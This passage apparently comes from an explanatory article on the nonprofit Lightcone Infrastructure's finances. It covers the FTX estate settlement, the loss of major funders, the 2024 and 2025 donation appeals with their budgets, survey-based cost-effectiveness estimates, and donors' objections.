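It is hard to tell whether Lightcone would have done better by holding out. *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that FTX had agreed to drop its claims against six political organisations for about $28.75 million. A plaintiff may drop a case because it expects to lose or because the other side has paid. The Goodly ruling suggests that a charity, at least, could not count on getting out of such a suit early.

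### Who paid

Tallinn and the parent organisation of SFF provided the $1.7 million as an advance on later donations. SFF's advisers can still recommend grants to Lightcone, but Tallinn expects to pay only half of each until the withheld halves total $1.29 million. If the advisers recommend $600,000, Lightcone receives $300,000 and the other $300,000 counts towards the advance. Lightcone therefore needs $2.58 million in recommendations before it gets full grants again, which leaves a shortfall in its later budgets.

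The remaining $410,000 of the settlement is in effect a gift. Habryka attributes the lower figure to complicated negotiations, after which Tallinn thought it was fairer. Tallinn also had his own loan to consider, since a judgment for the full amount might have left Lightcone unable to pay the interest on Lighthaven.

### Should Lightcone have returned the money sooner?

Critics on the EA Forum thought Lightcone should have offered to return the money without waiting for a lawsuit, since it might have come from fraud. One found Lightcone's conduct especially strange because Habryka had often written about the harm effective altruism did through its ties to FTX.

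The critic compared Lightcone with Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that ran several effective altruist projects. According to *EV updates*, the charities paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* reports that Zachary Robinson, the interim head of the American charity, said all of it was either FTX's own money or money whose original donors supported using it for the settlement. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a smaller grantee, also returned all its FTX money, according to its announcement, *BERI returns all FTX funds*.

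The American half of Effective Ventures may have had reasons besides conscience to return the 2022 payments. One commenter on *Habryka's Quick takes*, a page of his short posts, guessed that it had no workable defence for keeping them. Returning them could also get the estate to drop its claims to some small transfers from 2018 and 2019.

Habryka's main answer was that Lightcone, unlike Effective Ventures, no longer had the money. He says it had spent the grants or committed them in contracts before anyone knew about the fraud. By early 2023, after paying its outstanding renovation bills, Lightcone had run out of cash, and it stayed in the red until around the third quarter. Habryka asked its two largest funders for money to give to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused. SFF made a grant without specifying whether it was for that purpose, and the grant barely covered Lightcone's existing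 bills. Habryka says he would probably have returned the FTX money if Lightcone could have afforded to.

This is a reasonable explanation for not paying in 2023, although Lightcone was short of cash partly because it was renovating a hotel. Stopping the renovation halfway would have meant breaking contracts and owning a campus that could not earn anything. The explanation is weaker for not replying to the estate, because Lightcone could at least have said that it had no money and that the title company held the deposit, though its lawyers would have objected.

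The commenter on bankruptcy law was reluctant to support any reform that would leave the victims with no meaningful repayment in a case like Lightcone's. The commenter argued that a charity that has spent a stolen donation has at least got some good work out of the money, while the victims have got nothing. But if the victims are repaid, somebody else has to provide the money. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation paid FTX's creditors, and Lightcone is giving up part of its future grants for work it had already done with FTX's money.

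## Paying for Lightcone after FTX: lost funders and public appeals

The halved SFF grants mattered more because Lightcone had lost its other large funders. In 2022 its three large funders were FTX's charitable fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. By late 2024 FTX's fund no longer existed and Open Philanthropy had stopped giving to Lightcone. Habryka summarized this roughly as a loss of two-thirds of Lightcone's funding, with Tallinn's advance set to absorb another sixth. That left one sixth, if the three funders had given about equal amounts.

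### How the large funders fell away

In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone $2.96 million over two years. This included a $370,000 exit grant for work other than LessWrong, so the funder was already withdrawing from Lightcone's other work. Later, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone attributed this to concern for Moskovitz's reputation. As Habryka understood the rule, Good Ventures would not fund any organisation that did even a little "rationality community building". He found the exact boundary confusing, but Lightcone was clearly excluded.

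Habryka says that none of this was a judgment on Lightcone's work, and that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who worked on several Lightcone grants, partly confirmed this in a comment under the 2024 appeal. Rose thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive. But he wrote that Open Philanthropy had never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give, because Good Ventures left the field first. He wasn't sure what it would have decided.

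SFF kept giving, but one of its rules has been a problem for Lightcone since before the lawsuit. The rule bars SFF's advisers from recommending money for their friends, and Habryka estimates that this has usually excluded about half of them from recommending Lightcone. The excluded advisers are often the ones who know Lightcone best.

Habryka's work as a grantmaker kept Lightcone from seeking money from two smaller funders. He spent 10 to 20 percent of his time helping to run the Long-Term Future Fund, so Lightcone never applied there. It also avoided the EA Infrastructure Fund, because one of his colleagues worked on both funds. A reader thought this was a modest conflict of interest by effective altruism's standards. Habryka replied that if the colleague rejected Lightcone at one fund, he could retaliate against the colleague's favourite projects at the other, and that this would be hard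 to rule out. The Infrastructure Fund made a grant to Lightcone in 2025, but Habryka doubts its new leadership will make another.

Individual donors filled much of the gap in 2023. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Habryka put in about $300,000 of his own money at the end of the year, mostly from cryptocurrency that had risen in value. Lightcone meanwhile cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million.

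### The appeal of November 2024

Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank on 30 November 2024, when Habryka asked the public for $3 million. He posted the budget underneath, in answer to a reader who was thinking of donating:

| Budget for the coming year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six core staff | $1,400,000 |
| Running Lighthaven | $1,600,000 |
| Interest on the campus loan | $1,000,000 |
| Web hosting and software subscriptions | $120,000 |
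| Other software and accounting staff | $330,000 |
| **Total costs** | **$4,450,000** |
| Expected campus income | −$2,550,000 |
| **Shortfall** | **$1,900,000** |
| Interest deferred from 2024 | $1,000,000 |
| **To raise** | **$2,900,000** |

Habryka expected the campus to break even in 2025, so most of the $1.9 million shortfall came from LessWrong and the general staff. Most of the rest of the target was for interest the campus hadn't paid the year before.

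One donor gave $500 for LessWrong and worried that most of it would go to the campus. Habryka replied that LessWrong was more likely to drag down Lighthaven than the other way round. A more cautious member of his staff counted the deferred interest and the 35 percent of core staff time that would not go into LessWrong, and concluded that a little under half of the money would go to Lighthaven that year, and much less in later years. He also warned that a bad year for the campus could put the whole organisation at risk. After these replies, the donor doubled his gift.

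Habryka set a milestone for each million. The first million would probably cover the deferred interest, due in March, and keep Lightcone running until May. The second would last until November, when the next interest payment was due, and the third would cover that payment and the rest of the year.

Donors also got a T-shirt for giving $1,000 and a place on a public leaderboard for giving $5,000. For $1,000 they could also have a plaque on a bench at Lighthaven, but so many people wanted one that Lightcone ran short of benches and doubled the price. A donor called Drethelin opened the appeal with $150,000, and Lightcone named its northwest gardens after him for at least two years. Habryka wrote that he had neglected everyone but the very largest donors, and that he would rather depend on people who used the site than on philanthropists who knew about it third-hand.

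On 19 January 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that it had raised over $2.1 million and expected another $100,000 to $200,000. This was well short of $3 million but above $2 million, the level below which Habryka thought Lightcone would probably have had to close or make very deep cuts. He later recalled about 600 donors, an average of roughly $3,500 each. Many people made small gifts, but these did not account for most of the money.

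Lightcone's backup plan for covering the shortfall was to borrow against the building it owned next to the hotel, but lenders dislike nonprofits and offered poor rates. It avoided the loan only because SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave it more money in mid-2025.

Lightcone had also raised smaller sums through a page on Manifund, a site where donors can publicly back charitable projects. One reader of the November appeal said they had already given $600 there.

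### The evidence that Lightcone is a good use of money

Habryka told donors he thought no organisation had been more cost-effective than Lightcone at reducing the risk of human extinction from AI over the previous five years, though he said he could not be very confident of this. His best evidence came from two surveys by Open Philanthropy. It had surveyed people it thought were doing valuable work on global catastrophic risks, and asked what had led them to that work or made them better at it.

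About 200 people answered the first survey, in 2020. Open Philanthropy weighted each answer by how much good it expected the respondent to do, then divided each project's cost by its weighted score. LessWrong cost $46 per point, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum, and $273 for CFAR. Only SPARC, a summer programme for gifted high-school students, cost less, at $9, and volunteers do most of its work. The list was incomplete because Open Philanthropy chose organisations partly by how easily it could get their budgets. Lightcone also removed an organisation that had scored worse than LessWrong, at that organisation's request.

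About 350 people answered the second survey, in 2023. Open Philanthropy shared how often respondents had put each item among their top four but did not share costs, so Habryka divided the number of mentions by his own estimates of what each project had spent from 2020 to early 2023.

| | Mentions | Estimated yearly budget | Mentions per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and Lightcone | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 |
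| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 |

Habryka reasonably called this an abuse of numbers. The figures for 80,000 Hours and the conferences imply a period of three and a quarter years. Over the same period, Lightcone would score about 7.4 and the university groups 5.5, so his arithmetic slightly understates Lightcone's score. But Lightcone's 55 mentions combine 40 for LessWrong with 15 for its other work, and some respondents may have named both. With the 40 alone, Lightcone would score about 5.4 and fall behind 80,000 Hours. He also left out the 45 mentions of Yudkowsky's writing, which perhaps should count partly toward the site that hosts it. Habryka concluded that Lightcone is competitive with the best alternatives but that the case for ranking it first is unstable, which seems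 about right.

Rose thought the general method made sense and the surveys were large enough to take seriously. But the surveys could hardly detect harm. Open Philanthropy had invited people because they were doing work it approved of, so anyone who had lost interest in the subject because of LessWrong was unlikely to be among them. And a respondent who credited LessWrong with an important discussion might have had the same discussion on another site.

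His larger doubt was that a second million dollars may add much less than the first, because volunteers write most of what appears on LessWrong. Rose guessed that Lightcone's returns diminish more steeply than those of many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of three to ten, though he called the number "very made-up". Dividing Habryka's 6.8 by that factor would give between 0.7 and 2.3 mentions for an extra million, putting Lightcone below everything else in the table. Rose also saw points in Lightcone's favor, including the staff's pay cuts and the care they put into the site's design. He still thought that readers who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably count it among their best options.

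Whether the discount applies depends on how close Lightcone is to closing. If a donation keeps LessWrong open, it pays for the whole site, and the surveys are a fair guide to its value. If Lightcone would survive anyway, the donation pays for an extra feature or hire. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave $3,000 on roughly this basis. He chose a sum that would fund the website if everyone who used it did as he did. He thought that money beyond the $3 million needed to avoid major cuts would probably do more good elsewhere.

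Habryka also checked whether LessWrong could fund itself through advertising. At about $2 per thousand views, its 20 million yearly views would bring in $40,000, but the site costs more than $1 million. Buying the same traffic through adverts, at about $2 a click, would cost $40 million. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, so they do little to narrow down what the site is worth.

### Objections from donors

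A pseudonymous reader divided $1.4 million by six employees, got about $230,000 each, and asked whether Lightcone had considered cutting pay in half. Habryka replied that average pay had already been at half its normal level for six to eight months, and that he had given up his own entirely. The $230,000 also included payroll taxes, insurance, food and office space, and salaries alone were about 25 percent lower, at roughly $175,000. He thought he would lose staff if the cuts continued, so part of the $3 million was apparently meant to restore normal pay. A year later he said Lightcone's policy was to pay about 70 percent of what each person could earn in industry, and that the percentage was drifting down.

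**New features.** A researcher who used LessWrong daily thought it was a clear success but doubted that more spending would improve it. The researcher found the pages increasingly busy and the planned AI writing tools unappealing. Habryka predicted that the site would die slowly within three or four years if development slowed sharply. The old LessWrong had kept its moderators, servers and bug fixes, but it collapsed after failing to adapt to mobile phones. He expected AI chatbots to force a similar change, and guessed that they already sent the site 15 to 20 percent of its new users. The researcher became more optimistic after looking at earlier versions of the site. However, the old site had also lost its main authors, so outdated software may not fully explain its collapse.

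**The cost of LessWrong.** Under the next year's appeal, another critic argued that LessWrong did not have to cost $1.4 million a year, and that a frugal team could run a website of that size for a tenth or even a hundredth as much. The $1.4 million is too high for the site alone. In 2024, Habryka put its labour at about four people and $800,000, and its servers at $120,000. A tenth of that roughly $920,000 would not pay for the servers, so the critic's version would need a smaller hosting bill and no paid programmers or moderators. Habryka answered that people can run standard forum software cheaply, but that forums run that way have been dying for decades. Writers would still need a site to publish on, but Samin, who had objected to Lightcone's renting space to AI companies, added that they deserve most of the credit for LessWrong.

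One commenter valued only Lighthaven and wanted Lightcone to split up, arguing that LessWrong encouraged groupthink and had drawn discussion away from independent blogs. Someone replied with comment counts from two of those blogs in early 2017, before LessWrong relaunched. Most posts on the first had two or fewer comments. Posts on the second, by Zvi Mowshowitz, typically had about five and sometimes dozens, so that blog did have some discussion to lose.

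Some donors wanted to support only the campus and others only the website, but Lightcone does not really offer either choice. Habryka said earmarking would change nothing. If Lightcone already plans to spend $1 million on LessWrong and receives $500,000 marked for LessWrong, it can spend the marked money there and move $500,000 of its other funds elsewhere. Donors can still influence him by telling him what they want.

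### The December 2025 appeal

Lightcone Infrastructure used $3.1 million of donations in 2025. About $1.7 million went to LessWrong and the other projects, $400,000 to the campus, and the remaining $1 million to the deferred interest. Lightcone raised almost exactly the same amount over the year, which left it with less than a month's money in the bank when Habryka appealed again on 13 December.

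Without a second interest payment, Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026, and Habryka set a goal of $3 million. With $2 million it could carry on as before, take on at least one more big project and hire one or two people. With $1.4 million it would survive by mortgaging the neighbouring building, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and some lost income. If it raised less than that and he had no firm promises of more, Habryka expected to close Lightcone, start selling Lighthaven and find a good home for LessWrong's archive.

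SFF offered to add 12.5 percent to the first $2.6 million in donations made by the end of March 2026. Lightcone had applied for 25 percent, but Tallinn's advance halved the rate. A full match would bring in $325,000 and take the total to just over $2.9 million. *my 2025 donations so far* (2025) lists a $100,000 gift that SFF also matched. The donor had not known about the match and gave mainly out of respect for Habryka's thinking and judgement.

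Habryka also changed his case to donors, keeping the old surveys but putting more weight on *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, and Lightcone designed the website. Visitors had spent about 745,000 hours on the site, compared with the 579,000 hours of attention that 80,000 Hours counted in its latest report. Since 80,000 Hours has a budget of around $15 million, Habryka reasoned that anyone who thought 80,000 Hours was worth funding should value *AI 2027* at $15 million or more. He claimed 30 percent of the credit for Lightcone, or $4.5 million, more than twice what Lightcone needed for the year.

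The AI Futures Project put Lightcone's share closer to 15 percent, which would lower the figure to about $2.25 million, still roughly what Lightcone needed each year. But the hours people spent on the scenario are valuable only if it led them to better conclusions. Habryka, who thought its dates were too early, said this was likely but not obvious. The scenario was also a single success, and a donor in December 2025 was paying for Lightcone's future work, which included work on a sequel.

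Some donors stopped giving because of the new projects. One who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give again, and had little enthusiasm for influence campaigns or for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. Lightcone had built the report's website in a week, and the report's team had asked Habryka to add a note that hiring Lightcone did not mean endorsing its other work. The donor thought it unwise to put so much effort into helping people who did not want to be associated with Lightcone, and would have preferred one or two people to maintain LessWrong while the others did research or built something new.

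Another donor worried less about particular projects than about whether other organisations could use the money better. If ten kinds of AI safety work each produce one unit of good, and Lightcone makes all of them 20 percent better, Lightcone is worth two units, twice as much as a typical organisation. But if the best policy groups produce five, they should get the money. The numbers are invented, but a donor who reasons this way can admire Lightcone and still give elsewhere.

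One couple gave $100,000, about twice as much as the year before, mostly because less of their wealth was now tied up in private equity.

### The result, and 2026

By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's page on the donation website Every.org showed $1,457,155 raised towards $2 million. In August, it showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, only $1,200 more than in June.

That is just above the level at which Habryka expected Lightcone to close, but it is probably not the full result, because Lightcone also accepts money in other ways and the SFF match may not be included. The 69 supporters gave an average of about $21,000 each, six times the average in the previous appeal, which suggests that many smaller donors gave through other channels. If the match applied to all the donations on the page, it would add about $180,000 and bring the total to $1.64 million. Lightcone stayed open, and Lighthaven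 was still hosting events in September.

Habryka told readers they could also help by finding clients for the campus, which had many free dates after MATS left. For many weeks of the year, he would value a large $100,000 booking about as much as a $70,000 donation.

He also expected far more money to become available. In December 2025 he thought Anthropic's employees might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026, though he expected only about half of that to reach recipients. But he does not want Lightcone to depend on them. He would tentatively cap the share of its funding that comes from employees of companies developing advanced AI at 40 percent, because he thinks people in the same social circle could pressure Lightcone by threatening to withdraw together. He would not count safety researchers at Google DeepMind towards the limit, since he considers them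 more independent. New money could also help indirectly if it funded other charities and left their usual donors free to support Lightcone.

Moskovitz gave $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, is one of the organisations closest to Lightcone, which built the website for MIRI's 2025 book on the dangers of AI. The gift suggests that Moskovitz has no blanket objection to people from the rationality community. That may not help Lightcone, though, if he objects to paying for the community's meeting places.
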